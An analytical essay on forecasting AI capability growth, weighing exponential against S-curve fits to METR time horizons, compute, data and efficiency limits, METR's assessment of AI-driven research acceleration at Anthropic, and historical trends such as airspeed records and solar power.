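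Time horizons have no built-in maximum, but measuring capability in hours exaggerates gains. After METR's correction, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 53 minutes and Opus 4.6 had 11 hours 59 minutes. If hours measured capability directly, the gain between these two consecutive versions would exceed all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5, which few people believe. On the same task suite, the share of tasks a model completes rises by roughly six percentage points each time its horizon doubles. Results that curve sharply upward when plotted in hours therefore form a nearly straight line when plotted as the share of tasks completed.

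The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) shows the same pattern as the task count. If each doubling of the horizon adds five points, a steady gain of 15 points a year means the horizon doubles every four months. The same models' progress can therefore be linear on the ECI and exponential when measured by horizon.

Another possible reason for the exponential is that the time people need grows exponentially as a task gets harder for them, with a less able person taking some constant multiple of an abler person's time. METR's own engineers were about ten times faster than its contractors on tasks from maintaining METR's code. If human time does grow this way, steady gains in a model's ability would show up as exponential gains in hours. The hours still matter, since employers pay for labour by the hour, but exponential growth in hours need not mean exponential growth in skill.

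The scale used to measure progress can also bend the curve. If difficulty rises unevenly beyond METR's longest tasks, as Nguyen and Fithian think possible, models that improve at a constant pace could seem to accelerate or to approach a ceiling. The inflection point also depends on the units, and claims that it has passed refer to a curve plotted in hours. On METR's usual chart, which has a logarithmic axis, a logistic curve has no inflection point because its slope falls from the beginning.

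### The claim that the inflection has passed

Haosen Ge, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani made that statement in a February 2026 paper, a version of which the machine-learning conference ICML published as *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. The paper uses METR's own horizons. METR had said that S-curves fitted to its data put the inflection point far in the future, but Ge and colleagues fitted one to the data then available and found that the inflection point had already passed.

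The result of a fit depends heavily on which errors it minimises. METR minimises squared errors in the logarithm of the horizon, while Ge and colleagues fit their S-curve by minimising squared errors in raw time. Suppose a curve overshoots a five-hour model by 20% and a four-minute model by a factor of two. In raw time the misses are 60 minutes and 4 minutes, so after squaring, the five-hour model counts 225 times as much. In logarithms the misses are 0.26 doublings and 1 doubling, so the four-minute model counts about 14 times as much. A fit in raw time therefore depends mostly on the last few models, whose horizons are the least certain. This emphasis is reasonable because people care most about the longest horizons, but it discards most of the evidence that growth was exponential for years.

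Ge and colleagues also compared the models by their squared error in raw time. This favours a curve fitted to minimise that error over METR's line, which was fitted to a different objective, and they acknowledge that this makes the comparison unfair. They also acknowledge that their models have more adjustable parameters than METR's and that they measured all errors in-sample, on the data used for fitting. Extra parameters nearly always reduce in-sample error, whether or not they improve forecasts.

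The releases that followed did not fit the simple S-curve. Astral Codex Ten puts the paper first in a list of S-curves that forecasters announced too early, and says the next model landed off the curve. A rough calculation supports this. A logistic curve past its inflection is above half its ceiling, so it can't double again. GPT-5.2, the record holder before Opus 4.6, had a horizon of about six hours, so a curve that passed through that value after its inflection would have to level off below about 12 hours. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, but the interval was wide enough to make this weak evidence on its own. Claude Mythos Preview followed with at least 16 hours, and in METR's tests of November 2026, models finished tasks that take people about a working week.

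But the paper has a second model, which those early releases hardly test. In this model, capability is the product of two S-curves, one for base models and one for reasoning. The fitted inflection point for base capability is 21 November 2024, shortly after the first reasoning model appeared. The one for reasoning is 6 June 2026, which was still in the future when Ge and colleagues wrote. The model's forecasts are similar to METR's until about 3 July 2026, after which METR's keep climbing while the model's approach a plateau.

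Only evidence from the second half of 2026 can distinguish between those two forecasts. So far it favours continued growth. The doubling time in the November tests was about 3.6 months, and METR still sees an exponential trajectory for some capabilities, Newsroom America reports. But the tasks had changed, and five months is a short time to rule out a gradual flattening.

Ge and colleagues claimed less than their critics and their title imply. They presented the plateau as a highly plausible alternative to exponential growth, said that it assumes no further major breakthrough, and said they were not making a rigorous forecast. The abstract of *Position* gives its goal as exposing the fragility of exponential forecasts and ends with a call for better ways to evaluate AI forecasts. The failure of their simple curve supports that call. It also shows that S-curve forecasts are at least as fragile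 as exponential ones, because they have to specify a ceiling.

### Stacked S-curves

The idea of separate S-curves for separate methods can outlive the dates that Ge and colleagues attached to it. If capability is the product of a base component B and a reasoning component R, each with its own logistic curve, then its overall growth rate is the sum of theirs:

growth rate = r_B(1 − B/K_B) + r_R(1 − R/K_R)

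Suppose components B and R would each double capability every 240 days on their own. While both are far from their ceilings, capability doubles every 120 days. If R is still far from its ceiling, the doubling time rises to 160 days when B is halfway to its ceiling and to 240 days once B reaches it. It rises to 480 days when R is halfway to its own ceiling. If a third method with the same initial pace is introduced at that point, the doubling time drops back to 160 days.

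A series of S-curves can look like one exponential as long as new methods keep arriving. If each year brings a method whose ceiling is eight times that of the last, the best available model improves eightfold a year on average, a doubling every four months, even though each method flattens out. Nobody could tell from the overall curve that a year without a new method was coming.

If the gains from one component, such as larger pre-training runs, flatten, the total may still keep rising. A straight line in the total also doesn't show that any current method has room left to improve. Ge and colleagues likewise conclude from their model that the forecast depends on whether to expect another breakthrough as large as reasoning, and they leave that question to people who know the field. Curve fitting can't answer it, because there is no data to fit a third S-curve to until the third method exists.

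### Epoch's test for acceleration

Flexible curves have an advantage when judged on the data used to fit them, so a better test holds out some of the data. Epoch AI did this in April 2026 to test whether progress had sped up since 2023. It used four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and another built from WeirdML, the set of unusual machine-learning tasks.

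Epoch fitted eight candidate curves to each measure. They ranged from a single straight line, through separate lines for reasoning models and other models, to curves that get steeper over time. The most extreme was a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. Because Epoch took the logarithm of the horizons, a straight line on that measure already means that the horizons, in hours, grow exponentially.

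The test simulates forecasts made at successive dates. Epoch fitted each curve to the earliest results (for METR's horizons, those up to January 2024) and measured its prediction errors on all later ones. It then added the next result to the fitting data and repeated the process until the data ran out. Its main measure, chosen in advance, was the average error over the six months after each cutoff. Frequent releases can make progress look faster than it is, so Epoch also ran the test on daily values filled in between releases. Finally, it dropped single results or short stretches of data to see whether the ranking of the curves changed.

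On three measures, the pair of separate lines predicted best, with reasoning models both starting higher and improving faster. Several of the upward-bending curves did almost as well on individual measures, so Epoch considers the acceleration clear but can't give a precise growth rate. On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best.

This is stronger evidence than a fit to the whole record, but hindsight still helped. A forecaster in early 2024 couldn't have used the winning description, because the first reasoning model came out that September. The study establishes that progress sped up around 2024, but it didn't test whether progress is now heading for a plateau. Of Epoch's eight candidates, only those made of separate lines could have shown a slowdown, and none levels off at a ceiling.

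Epoch offers two explanations for the WeirdML result. The benchmark allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, and developers haven't focused on that setting in reinforcement learning. It also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a real change of pace might not show. The first explanation fits Epoch's general caveat that the three measures that accelerated are mostly about programming and mathematics, and that work that is harder to check may not have sped up in the same way. The study doesn't measure image generation.

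Another possible explanation is that the tests changed along with the models. Around 2024, researchers released many new benchmarks for mathematics, code and multi-step reasoning. These separate models about one and a half times as sharply as older benchmarks do, so the same improvement produces a larger difference in scores. The ECI corrects for this, but the correction is right only if every benchmark's scores rise along a curve of the same form. METR's suite also combines a set of very short tasks with a set of longer ones that seem to separate models more sharply. The two measures may therefore agree because they share a distortion.

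WeirdML can't settle this because it is both less of a training target and less sharp than the newer tests. The objection mainly concerns whether the pace changed in 2024. It gives no reason to expect a ceiling soon.

### How far ahead a fitted curve can reach

An exponential forecast can be useful even if the true curve is logistic, provided the forecast is short. Let s be the share of the ceiling that models have reached today and T₀ the original doubling time. After a time t, the exponential overshoots the logistic curve by this factor:

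overshoot = 1 − s + s × 2^(t/T₀)

With a T₀ of 120 days, that gives the following results.

| Share of the ceiling reached today | Time until the forecast is twice too high | Overshoot after one year | Overshoot after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 26 months | 1.07 times | 7 times |
| 10% | 14 months | 1.7 times | 57 times |
| 25% | 9 months | 2.8 times | 140 times |
| 50% | 6 months | 4.6 times | 280 times |

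Even if today were the inflection point of an S-curve, an exponential forecast for the next six months would be off by at most about a factor of two, which is the error METR reports for a single time-horizon estimate. Over three years, the forecast depends more on the curve's unknown ceiling than on anything in the data.

An error in the slope distorts a forecast sooner than an error in the curve's shape. METR's trends with doubling times of 89 and 196 days differ by a factor of 4.7 after a year, so choosing between them changes the forecast as much as learning that the inflection point is today. Extrapolation can also underestimate growth. In a January post for METR (2026), one of the original study's main authors wrote that horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months since the study's publication. The study's long-run doubling time of seven months would have produced 2.4-fold growth.

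The record does rule out low ceilings. If forecasters can be confident that growth has slowed by less than a quarter, then models have reached less than a quarter of the ceiling, so the ceiling is more than four times the present horizon. Growing fourfold takes two doublings, or eight months if the horizon doubles every 120 days. If forecasters could rule out a slowdown of more than a tenth, the ceiling would be at least ten times the present horizon, which is a little over a year of growth at the same pace, but nobody can yet measure the doubling time that precisely.

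For longer forecasts, some people use Lindy's Law. Astral Codex Ten applies it to the whole trend, counting seven years since 2019, and gets a 22% chance that the trend ends within two years. The result depends on the start date. According to the essay, the count should start at the last change in the trend, and Epoch found one in 2024. Counting from then, the trend is two years old and has a 50% chance of changing within the next two, though the change could as easily be another acceleration as a slowdown.

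The same essay recommends the rule only for people who don't understand the process behind the trend. Someone forecasting an epidemic can estimate the ceiling before the curve bends by counting the people still susceptible. For AI models, the corresponding quantities are chips, electricity, money, data and research effort, and none of them appears in a chart of scores against release dates.

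## What drives the gains and what could slow them

To forecast progress from inputs, researchers estimate how much computation developers can afford and how much capability they will get from it. They often combine the two as effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Algorithmic efficiency is the factor by which better methods reduce the compute needed for a given result, so doubling it doubles the effective compute of a training run of the same size. Money, power, chips and data matter mainly because they limit training compute or algorithmic efficiency.

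### Compute and what it requires

Epoch AI has estimated that the training compute of leading language models grew about fivefold a year from 2020. Recent growth may be a little slower. Epoch estimates that GPT-4 (March 2023) took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations and xAI's Grok 4 (July 2025) about 5 × 10²⁶, which works out to fourfold growth a year. Developers rarely publish these numbers now, but a rough outside guess, based on Anthropic's supply of chips, is that Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) took about 10²⁷. Newer models don't always take more compute, and Epoch judged that GPT-5 took less than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released six months earlier.

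Money is the most flexible limit. Ben Cottier and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the cost of the most expensive training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016 and would pass $1 billion by 2027. At that pace, the most expensive run would cost about $14 billion in 2030 and $80 billion in 2032. Companies can pay such sums only while revenue or investors' confidence grows too.

Power takes longer to obtain than money. In August 2025, Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute projected that the largest training runs would draw 1 to 2 gigawatts in 2028 and 4 to 16 gigawatts in 2030. One gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Power use has grown more slowly than compute because chips have become more efficient and runs have become longer. Runs can't keep lengthening for long, because one that takes more than a year risks being overtaken by a shorter one that starts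 later with better chips and methods.

The supply of chips sets another limit. Epoch estimates that the total computing power of Nvidia's installed chips grew about 2.3-fold a year between 2019 and 2024. If that continues while the computing power used in the largest training run grows fivefold a year, the run's share of the total will more than double every year. A share of 2% would reach 97% in five years. Companies also need chips to serve customers and test ideas, so growth in training compute must eventually slow to the growth rate of the total, unless chip production speeds up.

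Epoch concluded in a 2024 study that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations would probably be feasible by 2030, with power and chip manufacturing as the nearest limits. If the guess for Mythos Preview is right, training compute could grow 200-fold by the end of 2030, or slightly more than threefold a year. That would be slower than the trend of fivefold a year, even though the study is fairly optimistic.

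### Data and better methods

For a given amount of compute, developers get the best pre-training results by increasing model size and training data roughly in step. Compute depends on the product of the two, so if it grows fivefold a year, each should grow by √5, or about 2.2 times, a year. Alibaba trained Qwen3, released in April 2025, on 36 trillion tokens. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues estimated in 2024 that people have written about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text, after adjusting for quality and for the benefit of training on the same text more than once. At 2.2-fold growth a year, training data would go from 36 trillion to 300 trillion tokens in about two years and eight months, reaching that limit at the end of 2027. Villalobos and colleagues gave a range of 2026 to 2032.

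That limit applies to human text. Developers can also train on practice problems with checkable answers and on text that models write, although errors in that text may accumulate.

Progress in methods is harder to measure than compute. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given performance in language modelling had halved about every eight months since 2012. That is a 2.8-fold gain in efficiency a year, with a 95% interval of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold.

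In 2025 Hans Gundlach and colleagues questioned what that average represents. The trend implies a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but their experiments on small models and a survey of other work accounted for less than 100-fold. Most of the rest seemed to come from replacing an older network design with the transformer, whose advantage grows with the size of the training run. If that is right, efficiency depends partly on compute, and a chip shortage would slow growth in both.

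### Computation when answering

A model can also use more computation for each answer. OpenAI's reasoning model o3, previewed in December 2024, scored 75.7% on the ARC-AGI puzzles in one setting and 87.5% in another that used 172 times as much computation. The score rose 11.8 points over 7.4 doublings of computation, an average of 1.6 points per doubling.

The cost of each answer and the wait for it limit this approach. Falling prices help a lot. Epoch found in 2025 that the price of reaching a fixed level of performance had fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task. Waiting time is harder to reduce. Extending a model's work from one second to one hour is a 3,600-fold increase, and another increase of that size would extend it to 150 days.

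Reinforcement learning similarly let developers increase one kind of computation very quickly. If it accounts for 1% of a developer's training compute, a tenfold increase adds only 9% to the total, but once it accounts for half, the same increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. By July 2025, Grok 4 already used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training, according to xAI. Some forecasters therefore expected progress to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning could no longer grow faster than the whole budget. METR's doubling time of about 3.6 months for recent models doesn't yet show such a slowdown.

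### What happens if compute growth slows

If compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold. If compute growth falls to twofold, effective compute grows sixfold. To convert this into capability, suppose that each multiplication of effective compute by the same factor adds the same number of points on an index such as the ECI. The pace is then proportional to the logarithm of yearly growth:

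new pace / old pace = ln(6) / ln(15) = 1.79 / 2.71 = 0.66

Progress slows by about a third, although the growth factor has fallen by more than half. A pace of 15 ECI points a year would fall to 10. At five points per doubling, time horizons would double every six months instead of every four. After three years they would be 64 times as long, compared with 512 times at the old pace.

| Yearly growth in compute | Yearly growth in efficiency | Effective compute | Pace compared with the first row |
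|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 3 times | 15 times | 100% |
| 2 times | 3 times | 6 times | 66% |
| 2 times | 2 times | 4 times | 51% |
| None | 3 times | 3 times | 41% |
| 5 times | 45 times | 225 times | 200% |

Gundlach's results and ordinary experience suggest that researchers need compute to find better methods. If so, the third row is the most relevant, and a slowdown in compute would cut the pace of progress by about half rather than a third.

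The logarithmic assumption is doubtful. Its best support comes from pre-training, where prediction error falls smoothly as compute grows, but prediction error doesn't measure the ability to finish a task. The reasoning models of 2024 are direct evidence against a fixed relation between compute and capability. When they appeared, progress sped up on three of the four measures Epoch AI studied, with no comparable jump in the growth of training compute. Developers had found a way to get more capability per operation on those tasks. The formula can account for this only afterward, as a burst of efficiency, so it is better for estimating the effect of changing one input than for forecasting the pace of progress.

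### Inputs for images and for code

Image models depend less on the largest training runs and more on information about what pictures contain and which ones people like. Captions describe what pictures contain, so a better captioning model can improve the training data without new images. OpenAI trained DALL-E 3 with 95% machine-written captions and 5% original ones. The language model inside an image system also improves as language models in general do. Spending on language models therefore helps image generation too.

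Human preferences are harder to scale. For Pick-a-Pic (2023), Yuval Kirstain and colleagues collected more than 500,000 comparisons of pictures through a public website. Developers can use such votes to train a network that scores pictures, or they can train the image model on the votes directly. Bram Wallace and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion XL directly in 2023, and people preferred its pictures to those of the original model. Either way, the data reflect the tastes of particular voters looking at pictures from particular models. When models improve, the old votes are little help in choosing between two good pictures, so developers need new votes.

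Feedback is easier to get for code because programs can check whether code works. John Yang and colleagues built SWE-smith (2025), a set of 50,000 practice tasks from 128 projects, by breaking working code so that existing tests failed. The set has more than 20 times as many tasks as the original SWE-bench. Long tasks are likely to limit this feedback. A model gets one pass-or-fail result from an eight-hour attempt, but could get 96 from five-minute attempts in the same time. Intermediate checks help, but someone has to design them, and for a large program it isn't obvious which intermediate states are good.

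### The argument that scaling is running out

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told a research conference in December 2024 that pre-training in its current form would end, because compute was growing but the supply of internet data was not. GPT-4.5's results two months later seemed to support his prediction. It was OpenAI's largest model at the time, but in the company's tests it solved 38.0% of the coding tasks in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 30.7% for GPT-4o and 61.0% for o3-mini, a much smaller reasoning model.

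These results show that enlarging pre-training was a poor way to improve coding in early 2025. They also show how overall progress can continue when one method reaches its limit. o3-mini's advantage came from reinforcement learning and more computation per answer, neither of which depends on having more internet data. Sceptics reply that these methods also have limits and work best where answers can be checked.

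In a 2020 study by Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, prediction error fell in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.05. Halving the error therefore takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much compute. Toby Ord finds it odd to call this impressive scaling, since most engineers would call such a method very inefficient.

Developers have nevertheless kept increasing effective compute exponentially. If it grows 15-fold a year, a millionfold increase takes about five years, and if it grows sixfold, nearly eight. A small fall in error can also matter more than its size suggests, because errors compound over long tasks. Ord's argument implies that progress depends on inputs growing at rates that can't last, and that slower growth in inputs would slow gains in capability even if the methods still worked. It doesn't imply that a ceiling is imminent.

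That dependence would weaken if AI itself became the growing input, by doing more of the research.

### METR's study of Anthropic

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives one sign that this has begun. The company's engineers ship, on average, eight times as much code per quarter as they did in 2021–2025. But more code does not necessarily mean better models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, addresses the harder question of whether the models are improving faster.

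METR put the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. The team conducted about fifteen interviews and examined data on pre-training, reinforcement learning, compute, headcount and scores for unreleased models. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free. One team member received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during this period, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work.

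The main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but they wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

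Including unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three such models, which finished training between July and October 2026. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors), Mowshowitz (2026), who blogs as thezvi, observes that someone who saw only public models could argue for a single step up at Mythos Preview, followed by the old pace. The internal models make that argument hard to maintain. Whether the gain was a single step or a lasting acceleration matters for extrapolation, because a single step leaves the future slope unchanged.

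METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI causes most of today's acceleration, perhaps 80%. If Anthropic is improving its models at 1.9 times the old pace and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be about 1.2 times the old one. METR thinks other causes were probably important when the acceleration began in late 2025. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that new staff, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but don't explain why it lasted.

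The public cannot check much of this reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. It also withdrew a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety, and did so before METR had reached a conclusion. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He argued that publishing the causes would show other developers how to go faster, and he promised Anthropic's own analysis "in the coming weeks". He agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research but found it hard to say by how much.

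*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's public August report put the speed-up below a factor of two, while the private version said it was plausibly above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. That is only slightly below two, but the difference affected whether readers thought Anthropic had reached a threshold in its own safety policy. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

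### How strong the evidence is

The estimate of 1.9 is a ratio, so it depends on the old pace as much as on the new one. METR lists an unusually slow period at Anthropic before October 2025 as one reason it might be overestimating the acceleration. Anthropic's chart from April gave an old pace of about 15.5 points a year, and 1.9 times that is about 29 points. If the company's normal pace had been 21 points a year, 29 points would be only 1.4 times as fast.

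METR gets 1.4 when it includes models from all developers, and its estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis. It says the figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. The public frontier also stayed close to its old pace, gaining about 15 ECI points a year between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra. The pace inside Anthropic could still have doubled if the company was catching up or had not released its best models, but the study isn't evidence that the whole industry's pace has doubled.

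If five points still correspond to one doubling of the time horizon, 29 points a year means a doubling about every two months. METR's November tests of public models gave a doubling time of 3.6 months. The two results come from different models and tasks, so neither refutes the other, but projecting recent horizons forward at Anthropic's new pace combines numbers that don't yet agree.

In Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, Dean Ball of OpenAI relays two further objections from people who doubted the results, including David Holtz, also at OpenAI, and Seb Krier of Google DeepMind. Some critics pointed to the missing evidence, and some observed that Anthropic's spending on compute seems to be growing even faster than its capabilities. METR's finding answers only part of the second objection, because training compute can grow at its usual pace while a company spends far more on experiments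 and on running the AI agents that do research. AI labour would then be a real cause of the acceleration, but it would still depend on chips and power.

The workers' estimates are very large and hard to interpret. In informal Slack polls, users of Anthropic's best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what staff had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reaches a similar number by a different method. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the study or see the redacted evidence.

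Her argument starts from effective compute. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, better methods must supply all the extra progress. In the earlier example, doubling a pace of 15-fold growth means 225-fold growth, and with compute still growing fivefold, efficiency must grow 45-fold instead of threefold. On a logarithmic scale that is 3.5 times as fast. Cotra uses milder assumptions and gets 2 to 3 times. Researchers also need compute for experiments. If labour and experiment compute contribute equally, as in

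pace of discovery ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

then tripling the pace through labour alone takes nine times the labour. Cotra therefore gets a range of 4 to 9 times, which she raises to about 10 because easy ideas run out sooner when research goes faster.

The match with the polls is less impressive than it looks, partly because the square root is an assumption. If labour's exponent were two-thirds, tripling the pace would take only five times the labour, and if it were one-third, 27 times. The polls also measure how productive people feel, and programmers can easily mistake faster coding for faster research. But Cotra is still right that doubling overall progress takes much more than doubling research labour when compute growth is unchanged and methods are only one input.

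### Will the acceleration feed itself?

Faster research brings better models sooner, and better models may speed up research again. Whether this loop speeds up or slows down depends on how quickly the remaining ideas become harder to find. Suppose each doubling of efficiency makes the next one take 1.4 times as much work, but also lets AI do research f times as fast. If other inputs stay fixed, each doubling takes 1.4/f times as long as the previous one.

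If f is 1.1, each interval is 27% longer than the last and progress slows. If f is 1.4, the intervals stay equal. If f is 1.6, each interval is 12.5% shorter than the last, and their sum, a geometric series, never exceeds eight times the first interval. In theory, infinitely many doublings would fit into that time, but in reality the process would run into limits on chips, power or experiments first.

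Naam, in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, argued in September that the loop would need to be roughly five to ten times as strong to sustain itself. He accepted that AI already makes researchers more productive and that strong models can improve smaller ones. But he doubted whether systems can link many research tasks over weeks without human help, and noted that in OpenAI's internal data they work unaided for much shorter stretches than benchmarks suggest.

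METR's study came six weeks later and weakens the expectation that AI's contribution would remain small, but it doesn't directly test Naam's main claim. A self-sustaining loop would make the pace keep rising, and comparing average slopes before and after October 2025 can't show that. A pace that doubles and then stays constant is compatible with a fading loop that received one strong push. METR does mention signs that some growth rates have risen further, and it found no evidence that bottlenecks in methods, training compute, experiment compute or data would stop further progress within 12 months. However, its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more, and it isn't confident in its current view.

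The two also agree that humans remain necessary. METR reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, although researchers described early signs of this. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist, expects people to keep doing the work between well-defined tasks, such as deciding what to attempt and judging whether a result matters. He argues that people can delegate a task without necessarily automating the whole process or making progress faster. His example is software engineering, where models now write nearly all the code at some companies but the number of releases has risen only moderately.

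That precedent is a good reason to distrust figures for the amount of code written or the share of tasks delegated. It is a weaker objection to METR's comparison, which measures the resulting models. The more relevant doubt, which METR shares, is whether those models are better outside the checkable tasks that AECI covers.

### Deliberate slowdowns

Developers could also slow progress on purpose. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. He wanted safety measures to catch up. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump opposed it. But Anthropic was preparing to sell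 shares to the public, which gave it a commercial reason to keep improving its products.

Anthropic's postponement of its next pre-training run illustrates the effect of a short delay. Two months of progress amounts to 2.5 index points at the old pace of 15 points a year. At METR's faster estimate, it is about five points, or one doubling of the time horizon. The company would not necessarily lose all of that. If it continues to add chips and improve its methods at the rates in the worked example, a run that starts two months later has 57% more effective compute. The next model would arrive later but be somewhat better than the one originally planned.

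A short delay of this kind shifts the trend line to the right, and growth resumes afterwards. A lasting limit on training compute would flatten the line. If all the leading companies held compute growth to twofold a year, progress would slow by a third to a half on the assumptions above, and perhaps by less if AI researchers found better methods. A limit at one company would have much less effect on industry records, because a rival could set the next record.

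Someone who sees only released models could mistake a deliberate pause for a technical ceiling. Information about the company's internal models and inputs, such as compute, would help tell the two apart. At a ceiling, larger training runs and better methods would bring little improvement even inside the company. A company that had paused would leave compute idle, use it for other work, or hold back finished models. METR could look for these differences at Anthropic because it saw internal scores, but most forecasters have only release dates and public benchmarks.

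## Other technologies as reference cases

A chart of scores can't show where the ceiling is, so many people look at how other long trends ended. A set of past cases that a forecaster treats as similar enough to guide a forecast is called a reference class. In his May 2026 essay on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander uses airspeed to show that a technology can level off, and solar power and birth rates to show that forecasters often expect a levelling-off too early. Some of his details need corrections that affect what the cases show.

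### Airspeed

Alexander describes three or four generations of aircraft engine, each of which improved until it reached its limits and was replaced by a better one. The last in his account was the ramjet, which uses the aircraft's speed to compress incoming air and reached its limit at about 3,500 km/h.

FAI's *Eldon Joersz* (2016), from the federation that ratifies aviation records, describes how Joersz and George Morgan flew a Lockheed SR-71 at 3,529.56 km/h on 28 July 1976. No crewed jet has officially flown faster since. The record's official entry, FAI's *Eldon W. Joersz (USA)*, lists the engine as a turbojet, which is only half right. NASA's *SR-71 Blackbird* explains that at three times the speed of sound, the turbojets themselves produced less than 20% of the thrust, while air that bypassed them made the system work like a ramjet.

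Ramjets had not reached their limit either. NASA mentions a ramjet missile that slightly exceeded Mach 5. The SR-71 had a lower limit because its compressor could not safely get hotter than 427 °C, the temperature it reached when Joersz set the record.

The table shows how fast the official record grew.

| Period | Record at start and end (km/h) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1906–1939 | 41 to 755 | 9.4% |
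| 1939–1955 | 755 to 1,323 | 3.5% |
| 1955–1965 | 1,323 to 3,332 | 10.0% |
| 1965–1976 | 3,332 to 3,530 | 0.5% |
| Since 1976 | 3,530 | None |

In percentage terms, the airspeed record grew as fast in the decade before it stalled as in the early years of flight. Part of that growth was a single jump in 1956, when the Fairey Delta 2 raised the record by more than a third, but after that jump it still grew by 6.8% a year until 1965. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* calculates an average gain of 16 mph a year before the Fairey Delta 2 and 129 mph a year from then until 1965. At the faster pace, the record would have reached about 3,490 mph in 1976, but the SR-71 set it at 2,194 mph that year.

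Aircraft speeds stopped rising mainly because of cost. Invention & Technology's *The Closing of the Aviation Frontier* describes three Mach 3 projects (a bomber, an interceptor and an airliner) that their backers cut back or abandoned between 1959 and 1971. The National Academies' *Aeronautical Technologies for the Twenty-First Century* (1992) considered Mach 3.2 the highest feasible speed for a future supersonic airliner and expected lower speeds to be more competitive. The IPCC's *Aircraft Historical and Future Developments* expected no significant increase in the average speed of ordinary civil aircraft over 50 years, for physical and cost reasons.

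Even the last gain is misleading, because the technical progress behind the 1976 record was more than a decade old. The SR-71 first flew in 1964, and Joersz told FAI that nobody doubted it could break the record. The Air Force scheduled the flights partly to keep an expensive aircraft in the public eye. Airspeed shows that a trend can stop because nobody wants to pay for the next step, without first slowing gradually as a logistic curve does.

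### Solar power and birth rates

Alexander reproduces a chart of successive official outlooks for solar power, credited to A.E. Hoekstra. He says that each outlook showed yearly additions leveling off, but that deployment kept growing at the same rate. He attributes the outlooks to a "World Energy Organization", but WEO stands for *World Energy Outlook*, an annual report by the International Energy Agency.

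Extrapolation can also overshoot. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, compared a simple extrapolation with one of the agency's scenarios. The scenario, which assumed strong growth in renewable energy, had solar panels generating 16% of the world's electricity in 2050, which now looks too cautious. The extrapolation had solar power supplying 20% of all energy consumption by 2027. That was much too high, since solar supplied about 7% of the world's electricity in 2024, and electricity is only about a fifth of the energy that consumers use. Farmer and Lafond had warned that production seemed more likely than cost to depart from its exponential trend.

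Solar costs fell faster than the trend predicted. Farmer and Lafond expected the price of a solar module, 82 cents per watt in 2013, to keep falling by about 10% a year. At that rate it would have been about 27 cents in 2024, but manufacturers were selling modules for around 10 cents. Anyone who cites solar power as a success for extrapolation needs to specify whether they mean cost or deployment.

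Alexander gives the example of United Nations birth-rate projections for countries where births are declining. He says the projections keep predicting that the decline will slow, but it continues at the same rate. He says it may have stopped in South Korea last year, while births in Colombia and Chile are still declining. The example supports his point that a trend needn't slow when forecasters begin to find it extreme. But it is weak evidence of how often such projections fail, because he chose countries where the decline had continued. A fair test would include every country for which the UN predicted a slowdown.

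### Transistors and epidemics

The number of transistors on a chip is the usual example of exponential growth that lasted. In 1965 Gordon Moore projected that the number of components on a chip would double every year for a decade. In 1975 he changed the doubling time to two years, which is now the usual version of Moore's law. Over ten years, doubling every year produces a 1,024-fold increase, while doubling every two years produces a 32-fold increase. Growth remained exponential, but a forecast that kept the original rate would soon have been far too high.

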